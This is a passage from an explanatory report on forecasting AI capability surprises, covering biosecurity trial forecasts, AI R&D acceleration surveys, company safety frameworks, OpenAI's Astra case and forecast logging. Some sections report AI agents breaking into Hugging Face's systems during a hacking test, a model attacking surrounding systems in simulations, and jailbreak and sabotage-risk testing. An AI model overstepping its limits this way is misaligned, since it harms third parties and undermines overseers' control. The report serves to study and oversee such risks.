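| 50% | 1.3% |

These answers fit a simple pattern in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on how well novices do in a laboratory, and the other 0.1 grows in proportion to their success rate. A success rate of 25% would then give a risk of 0.7%, and a rate of 50% would give 1.2%. On this reading, the forecasters connected only about a third of the current risk with the skill the trial measured, so a fivefold improvement in that skill would only about double the total.

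The hypothetical estimates may again be too high. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. But when asked to suppose that 25% of the AI group had succeeded in a later trial, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%. The cases aren't identical, because only 5% of the internet group succeeded in the hypothetical trial, but the difference is in the same direction as the one between the two surveys.

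After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the newer models, these forecasts could be too low.

### What faster AI research would do to risk

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey on a different danger, that AI could speed up its own development and disrupt society. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports answers from eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The first question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, defined as six years' growth in effective compute within two years. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

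The two groups nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters, so their main doubt seems to have been whether AI would become that capable, which a test result could settle.

The experts and superforecasters did not agree, however, on the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. If both estimates had doubled, for example, 18% would have become 36%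 and 0.5% would have become 1%.

Their written reasons help explain the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. The groups disagreed most about the later links in the chain, about which a capability surprise provides little evidence.

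A sample of eighteen people is too small to give exact figures, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts also were not representative of AI researchers in general.

Measurements so far don't show the acceleration in the question. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, not a tripling. Owen (2026) answered no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results. In another pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up, but only on one programming task.

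### Do accurate forecasters give better risk estimates?

A surprise might still help forecast risk indirectly, by showing whose judgement to trust. If the people who best predicted AI's test scores also agreed with each other about its dangers, others would have a reason to adopt their risk estimates.

Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about any of the long-run risks.

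Accuracy may still be relevant. Most of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI, and superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, which makes any relationship harder to detect. But the chain is also a reason to expect a weak relationship, because predicting a mathematics score correctly shows good judgement about what AI can do, not about how often people will misuse it or how well governments will respond.

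In Parry and colleagues' survey, the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best differed only slightly from the full group. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% at first, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, so their lower estimates could reflect superforecasters' general outlook rather than special insight into the risk.

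More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the surprisal will be 6.6 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. That would be strong evidence about which group understood the pace of AI, but again only indirect evidence about which group was right about the danger.

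### Should a surprise raise the estimate of risk?

The chain supports raising the risk estimate because, if the other links stay the same, a higher probability of a dangerous capability can only increase the risk, and less time to prepare increases it further. The rule should work in both directions, and the forecasters who lowered their estimates after the trial were applying it. It is harder to say how much an estimate should change. The 2025 study suggests as much as fivefold for the virology test, but the later survey suggests that people who had time to absorb the result changed their estimates much less. Forecasters should probably treat conditional forecasts made in advance as a rough upper limit on the change.

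Critics reply that benchmarks are weak evidence about harm in the real world. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that most benchmarks test whether a model can do a task, while a test for danger should measure how the model changes what a realistic attacker could do. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces a review of the gap between biosecurity tests and estimates of actual risk. The trial is the best evidence for the critics' view. According to METR, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, yet novices who could use it and similar models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices without access.

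This is a good reason to discount a high score, but not to ignore it. The trial studied beginners, and people with more training might make better use of the same model. Trials are also slow. This one took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Companies released four leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and the results came out six months later. Someone who waits for a trial before changing a risk estimate will always be judging older models. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks mean, which would shorten the delay.

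A company could once rule out some risks with an inexpensive test, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to add much danger. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies have lost that reassurance. A high score does not show that the danger is real, which makes it less useful than a low score was. The virology result may therefore matter most for removing a reason to think the risk was low.

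Others argue that faster progress may also strengthen defences. A model that could help an attacker might also help scientists detect an outbreak sooner or develop a vaccine. In the chain, this would lower the probability that safeguards fail. If a capability made harmful attempts five times as likely, safeguards would have to fail a fifth as often to keep the risk the same.

The experts in the 2025 study seem to have doubted that this would happen by itself. They estimated the total risk of an epidemic, so their 1.5% already included any benefit they expected AI to bring to defence. The safeguards that brought their estimate close to the baseline in the influenza scenario were laws and company rules, which people have to agree on and put into practice. An attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available. A capability that arrives five years early therefore helps the defence only if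 people use it for defence and adopt the rules about as quickly.

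## What do AI companies do when a model exceeds expectations?

The leading AI companies have written safety frameworks, which are rules for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. They build these frameworks around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. The thresholds have no dates, so the same rules apply if a model reaches one years early. But the company may then notice too late or have no safeguards ready.

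### The three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it would create a new kind of threat. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, has "critical capability levels" for similar risks and for harmful manipulation. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and for automated research.

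| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a new assessment | Each new frontier model, and smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | The first release of a new frontier model, and later versions with materially greater ability | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, and a separate analysis when a model goes well beyond those already analysed |
| Warning before a threshold | Test scores, chosen in advance, that may indicate a threshold | Alert thresholds set below each critical level | No fixed margin |
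| If a model crosses early | High: safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A response plan, usually with stronger security and safeguards | Planned safeguards and a published analysis, with a duty to delay in only two situations |
| Where a forecast counts | Deciding whether to test during development, and taking extra care with models forecast to reach Critical | Setting the alert threshold | The research threshold, which Anthropic can cross by expecting progress to double |

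None of the three companies commits in its framework to giving a date or probability for reaching the next threshold. Only OpenAI makes surprise itself a trigger. Applying that trigger means comparing a model with what people expected of it, but OpenAI doesn't require anyone to record those expectations beforehand.

Google's alert thresholds involve the most forecasting. Each should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google has to estimate how much models will improve by then. If progress is faster than it assumed, Google can test more often or move the threshold. It can also move the threshold after a model sets off the alert, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense if the test was too easy, but it also makes the alert less binding.

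Anthropic has loosened its rules the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk. Both of the new promises apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold, so an unexpectedly strong biology result would not trigger either. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

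Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy sets no deadline for making that decision.

### How much warning does a margin give?

Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a threshold, and Anthropic repeated them whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. In the worst case, a model just misses the warning level at one test and is only a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the threshold at the next.

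How long a margin measured in effective compute lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example Anthropic uses, a 1.5-fold margin lasts about two months. At twice that pace, it lasts about one month. The margin still gives a warning when progress speeds up, but it leaves less time to build safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It saw little risk in this while abilities improved smoothly, but thought that numerical predictions might eventually become necessary. Eighteen months later, Mythos Preview's two-month gain on Anthropic's capability index was about three times what the old trend predicted.

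### What companies can predict before training

Companies can predict a model's training loss quite accurately. As the computing power used for training, *C*, increases, the loss usually follows a smooth curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to small models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the loss falls towards *c*, the part that more computing power can't remove.

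OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known example of an AI company predicting a model's performance. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. To do this, it extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself.

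In the same report, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of programming problems. In another test, models judged whether a bet had been a good decision, given its odds and outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tried to predict ordinary test scores in two steps. They used small models to predict a larger model's loss on a test's correct answers, then converted that loss into a score. The small models took 1% as much computing power as the two larger models. The predictions were within 2 points on four multiple-choice tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

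Abilities that small models lack altogether are harder to predict, because there is no trend to extend. In 2024 Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the relevant task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. This sometimes let them predict its appearance in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If the computing power used for training grows ninefold a year, the method gives up to seven or eight months of warning.

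These methods often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published data on test scores and scale and found that only 39% of cases closely followed a simple scaling law. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Companies also improve models after the initial training that scaling laws describe. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning can also follow a predictable curve, and used the first half of a very long training run to predict the second. But they measured success on problems similar to those in training, so a company could not use such a curve to predict how well its model will break into computers. Better tools and prompts can add abilities after release, so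 OpenAI treats the result of any one test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

### When a company can't rule out a threshold

Companies can't predict these abilities well, so they often have to make decisions about models with ambiguous test results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for requiring them, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as a precaution the company has taken without direct evidence that a model had reached a threshold.

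Such a decision doesn't necessarily mean that the model surprised the company, which may have seen in advance that a test would soon stop ruling out danger. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology. That December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported a similar warning about hacking. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also announced an advisory council that would include experienced cyber defenders.

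In the spring of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert threshold for hacking. Google thought later versions might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

Automated research is harder to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model was below the AI research threshold in its policy at the time. But it wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

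In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns new weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's experience with its sixfold margin supports him. A test can show that one model falls short of the threshold, but without a reliable way to predict the next model's abilities, nobody knows how long later models will also fall short.

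### Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented case of a model reaching a threshold before its developer was fully prepared. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

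| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical |
| August 7, 2026 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run |
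| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Later tests left little doubt about the model's ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

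OpenAI's rule required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the response as a slowdown, and some training and testing continued. OpenAI may have satisfied its rule by announcing stricter controls at the same time as its finding. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI's framework did not yet define the Critical standard.

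It is also unclear how much of the delay the test results caused. In an earlier incident that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, but the two-week pause in training followed the incident.

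OpenAI's new safeguards included monitoring its models' reasoning and actions, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. The safeguards seem to have helped. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities and judged the remaining risk low enough for release. OpenAI designed these tests and decided what results were good enough.

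### When does faster research cross a threshold?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a threshold for AI that speeds up their own research. Anthropic's is met when the pace of progress doubles, if automation is plausibly a major cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. OpenAI's Critical level is met if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months, or if an AI is a better research scientist than any human.

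In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, so researchers would have to make three normal years' progress on algorithms in one.

On Cotra's rough assumption that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithms improve in proportion to the square root of researchers' speed. If researchers work *s* times as fast and the growth of computing power doesn't change, then

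overall pace = (1 + √*s*) / 2

| How much faster researchers work | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview) | 1.1 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff poll on Mythos Preview) | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2 times, Anthropic's threshold |
| 12 times (the highest later staff polls) | 2.2 times |
| 81 times | 5 times, OpenAI's Critical level |

Even if Anthropic's employees had been right about the fourfold gain, Mythos Preview would have been well short of the threshold. Redwood Research's criticism that the poll greatly overstated the gain therefore matters more for forecasts than for that decision. By autumn the choice of figure did matter, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was about two and the highest polls suggested something similar. The formula is too rough to settle the question, because weighting experiments somewhat differently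 would move the result across the threshold.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold as its models have approached it. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold requires AI progress to double, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the point when AI starts rapidly improving itself, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

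OpenAI publishes a more direct measure. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The odds of success nearly tripled. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The overall figure also depends on which tasks researchers hand over, so it will understate progress if they give agents harder work as the agents improve. It also can't easily be converted into the fivefold pace in OpenAI's threshold.

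OpenAI has also set goals with deadlines. It said in September 2026 that it had achieved an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals are more precise than most company leaders' predictions, but OpenAI gives no probabilities for them and decides itself whether it has met them.

### Does the EU require a forecast?

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the part of the EU's code that covers the most capable general-purpose models. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts they produce with other companies. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

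Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign can try to show compliance in another way.

The public may never see the estimates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the code, describes three risk tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control over AI, but gives no dates for reaching any of them. The code lets companies publish summaries while giving the full document to the EU's AI Office, so the office may have forecasts that nobody else can check. Anthropic's policy gives no dates either, but Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

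### Can outsiders tell that a company was surprised?

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update. In August the company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It also had to move unfinished work to more secure systems, which it would probably have done earlier if it had expected Astra to reach Critical.

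OpenAI had predicted only the order of events, however, so Astra may have arrived on schedule while the revision of the framework was late. The company had also warned about hacking eight months earlier. It may have foreseen rapid progress and still been surprised by how quickly a model went from High to Critical.

The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. It may have revised its research threshold because its models improved faster than it expected, or just because the original wording was unclear. It removes some information from its public risk reports, though at least 200 employees see the full versions. An outside reviewer must also see the full version when a report covers a model beyond the research threshold and the removals are significant. These employees and reviewers can better judge whether a result surprised the company, but only if someone inside wrote down what they expected.

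Companies also choose what to announce and when. A dramatic warning can both show that a company takes safety seriously and advertise a powerful product, so the tone of an announcement is weak evidence of what the company had expected. A probability published beforehand would be much more informative. If OpenAI had written in the spring that Astra had a 10% chance of reaching Critical, anyone could have measured in September how surprising the result was.

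## What record-keeping would make updating systematic?

A recorded probability for Astra would have shown how much the result surprised OpenAI, but not how far OpenAI should then have moved its next forecast. The arguments over METR's November report on Anthropic show why forecasters need to write down both what they expect and how each possible result would change their minds. Mowshowitz thought many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, and asked what they had expected METR to find. Tadepalli thought people were updating too quickly. If these people had recorded their expectations and planned updates in October, readers could check both complaints.

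A workable log has seven steps, and the first four come before the result:

1. Write the question, the closing date and the resolution rule, including what happens if nobody publishes a result.
2. Look up the best current result and record it with the day's date. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading companies released major models in 25 days in late 2025, so a baseline can go out of date within a month.
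3. Record the full predictive distribution and the reasons for it, and mark the inputs that are guesses.
4. For each range of outcomes, write down what the forecast will become.
5. When the result arrives, check the measurement. Then score the forecast and a simple rule on the same outcome.
6. Assign the error to chance, faulty measurement, a wrong input or a wrong model. If several causes are plausible, give each a probability.
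7. Publish the old and new forecasts together, and list every change separately.

Recording the reasons for a forecast helps most when the forecast fails. Cotra noted in Bio Anchors that she had researched algorithmic progress less than her other main inputs, so reviewers knew where to look first. Todd traced his errors to two causes and says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both at the end of 2025.

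### A sample entry

The forecaster in this entry is invented and uses the two trends from the doubling-time example. The baseline is real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date written | May 9, 2026 |
| Question | How many times will the longest 80% time horizon double by May 8, 2027? |
| Resolution rule | METR's published estimates. If METR changes its tasks or method, use the new version's figures for both the old leader and the new one. If METR publishes no new 80% estimate, the question is void (15% likely). |
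| Baseline | 3.1 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, reported May 8, 2026) |
| Model | 70% on doubling every 7 months, 30% on doubling every 4 months, with noise of 1.0 doublings |
| Forecast | Median of 13 hours, 80% interval from 5 to 38 hours |
| Main reason | Recent growth may have come from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which should slow down |
| Weakest input | The noise figure, a guess based on METR's error bars |
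| Simple rule to beat | Doubling every 131 days, METR's trend for 50% horizons since 2023, with the same noise |

The planned updates go in a second table. The hours assume that METR doesn't revise the baseline.

| Doublings | New horizon | Forecast | Simple rule | Planned probability of the 4-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | under 6 hours | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 to 2 | 6 to 12 hours | 30% | 18% | 13% |
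| 2 to 3 | 12 to 25 hours | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| 3 to 4 | 25 to 50 hours | 16% | 30% | 62% |
| More than 4 | over 50 hours | 6% | 11% | 86%, but review the model first |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. A rise of 3 to 4 doublings has a 34% chance under the faster trend and a 9% chance under the slower one, so it multiplies the odds of the faster trend by almost four. The forecaster can also check the plan for consistency. If she weights each planned probability by the chance of the result that calls for it, the average has to equal her current 30%, as it does here. If it came to 40%, she would have to change either the plan or the forecast.

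Suppose METR reports a horizon of 30 hours in May 2027. That is 3.3 doublings from 3.1 hours, which means 62% under the plan. But if METR has also replaced some of its tasks, and Mythos Preview scores 4 hours on the new version, the growth from 4 hours is only 2.9 doublings, which means 34%. The resolution rule's sentence about new versions prevents her from choosing whichever figure she prefers.

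Given the observed 2.9 doublings, her forecast has a surprisal of 1.7 bits and the simple rule has 1.4, so she did slightly worse than the rule. The result is well inside her interval, so chance could explain the miss. But growth continued at almost exactly METR's earlier pace, which counts against her main reason. She might put 60% on chance, 30% on having given the slower trend too much weight, and the rest on measurement or the model.

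### Simple rules as a standard

The log needs a simple rule because judgement often doesn't improve on one. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat an extrapolation of the current trend.

Some quantities have no published trend as tidy as METR's, but even a rough rule makes a useful standard. Lifland and colleagues gave one in August 2026 for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, and an automated coder corresponds to *U* times, then

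months to wait = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

where *d* is the time the extra speed, *u* − 1, takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speed-up of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra speed therefore has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

Kokotajlo's overall forecast, which also draws on other methods and allows for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of November 2027. If the predicted event happens, readers can check whether this forecast came closer than the three-number formula. They can also see how much the formula's result depends on the doubling time. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower, and the formula gave 21 months. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction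 for Mythos Preview's unusual strength, which would shorten the result to 15 months.

### Many forecasters, asked more than once

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts gave one of the largest gains in accuracy in the 2022 tournament. But adding more forecasters doesn't always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points.

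Choosing the best forecasters requires a record of their past accuracy. Sarma and colleagues cite research on a US intelligence agency's tournament, held from 2011 to 2015, in which giving more weight to forecasters with good records substantially improved the combined forecast. Nobody yet knows how to calculate such weights for questions that won't resolve for decades.

Asking the same people again separates changes of mind from changes in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute can make this distinction for the 264 people who twice answered its question about 2040, whereas the AI Impacts surveys drew mostly new respondents each time.

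Recording how named individuals revise their forecasts serves the same purpose. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts. Most moved their forecasts earlier from 2023 to 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved earlier. FutureSearch chose the researchers and treated slightly different definitions as equivalent, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. But the shared reversals suggest that these forecasters respond to the same news, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

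### Questions that resolve within two years

In their April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues' main recommendation on forecasting is to hold frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Artificial general intelligence will arrive at most once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it. They cite an analysis of 95 old predictions of when it would arrive, in which experts' answers looked no different from those of non-experts.

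Two years is short enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes while they still remember their reasons. One year was enough for AI Digest's questions to show that revenue forecasts were off by almost a factor of two. The review recommends tracking machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, and using standard question formats and resolution rules so that their scores are comparable. It also recommends questions about early indicators of later abilities, because success on an arbitrary one-year question may be weak evidence about the next decade.

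The review also recommends triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But it advises against "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that are hard to foresee. A planned update avoids part of this problem because the forecaster commits only to a probability, not to what a government or company should do.

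### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project already follows much of this procedure publicly. On April 2, 2026, it moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and gave four main reasons.

| Change | Type of reason |
|---|---|
| Used METR's Time Horizon 1.1 in place of the older version | Data |
| Added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Data |
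| Shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 | Judgement, based largely on the same data |
| Lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from 3 years to 1 year | Judgement, because Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo |

The third reason partly repeats the first two, so the three don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Lifland used the same data and settled on 4.5 months. The fourth reason is the hardest to check because no measurement shows what time horizon an automated coder needs.

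Cutting the requirement to a third probably accounted for about 6 months, or roughly a third of the total change, because it removes 1.6 doublings of 4 months each. This estimate is rough because the AI Futures Project's model lets growth speed up. The update doesn't state how many months each reason contributed. The project could make its revisions easier to assess by changing one input at a time and publishing the date after each change.

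In August the project published full probability distributions. According to Lifland and colleagues' figures, the three forecasters mostly agreed on how soon an automated coder could arrive but disagreed on how late it could arrive.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
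| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

They also tried to choose their inputs before seeing what dates the model would produce, which makes it harder to adjust the inputs until they give a comfortable answer. They disclosed one exception, that Lifland had looked at the simple formula's output before choosing inputs.

Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention. Some had assumed there would be none. From August, all the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the earlier dates are harder to compare with the later ones. A fixed question about slowdowns at the top of each log entry would have prevented the confusion.

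However, the project's updates don't say in advance how it would revise its forecasts in response to new evidence. If the project had written in August how it would respond to a 1.3-, 1.7- or 2.5-fold speed-up, readers could have compared that plan with its large revision in November. Outsiders can partly make up for this by entering their own figures on the project's website, which shows the resulting dates.

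The schedule of updates matters too, because forecasters who publish only after dramatic news will tend to leave out the quiet months, which are also evidence. The project meant to publish every quarter, but its second update came four and a half months after the first. The third came less than three months after that, mainly because of METR's report.

### Sealed forecasts inside companies

An AI company could fill in the same log before each evaluation of a new model. Staff who know how the company trained the model but haven't seen the test results would each give a separate probability for the model reaching each threshold.

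To prove that nobody changed the forecasts later, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast file, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the hash if the file also contains random text, but changing even one digit of the file would produce a different hash. When the company releases the model, it would publish the file beside the results so that anyone could check that it produces the same hash. For details that could help attackers, an outside reviewer could do the check instead.

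A hash alone doesn't stop a company from sealing several contradictory forecasts and opening only the most accurate one. The company would have to seal one file per evaluation and promise to open each by a fixed date, including those with inaccurate forecasts.

OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-4. It registered a prediction of the model's programming scores before training finished and later disclosed the part it got wrong. That prediction was about ordinary programming rather than a dangerous ability. It is unclear whether any AI company or outside evaluator now seals staff forecasts before its safety tests.

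Cotra, who works at METR, published ten predictions for 2026 in her personal newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five fields, including mathematics and game design, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The results can therefore show whether she overestimated or underestimated AI progress, and a company could use the same format for its threshold tests.

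Anthropic's staff polls are a poor substitute for recorded forecasts. The company asked staff about the present, and according to Tadepalli, they answered with emoji reactions in its workplace chat, where people can usually see how colleagues have voted. Tadepalli also shows why a company should ask for the same quantity in two ways. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. He doubts that staff would agree, even if they would readily report a sevenfold gain.

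Sarma and colleagues want companies to track how much of their own research AI does, in a standard format that they could later share with regulators. They expect a single company to hesitate to publish these figures, since its competitors might not publish theirs and the figures could attract regulation. Companies would be reluctant to publish their missed forecasts for the same reasons, and an industry agreement requiring every company to publish could reduce that reluctance.

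### AI forecasters as a standard

AI systems can now provide a cheap second opinion for every entry. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions. An AI forecaster can answer the same question every week, in several wordings.

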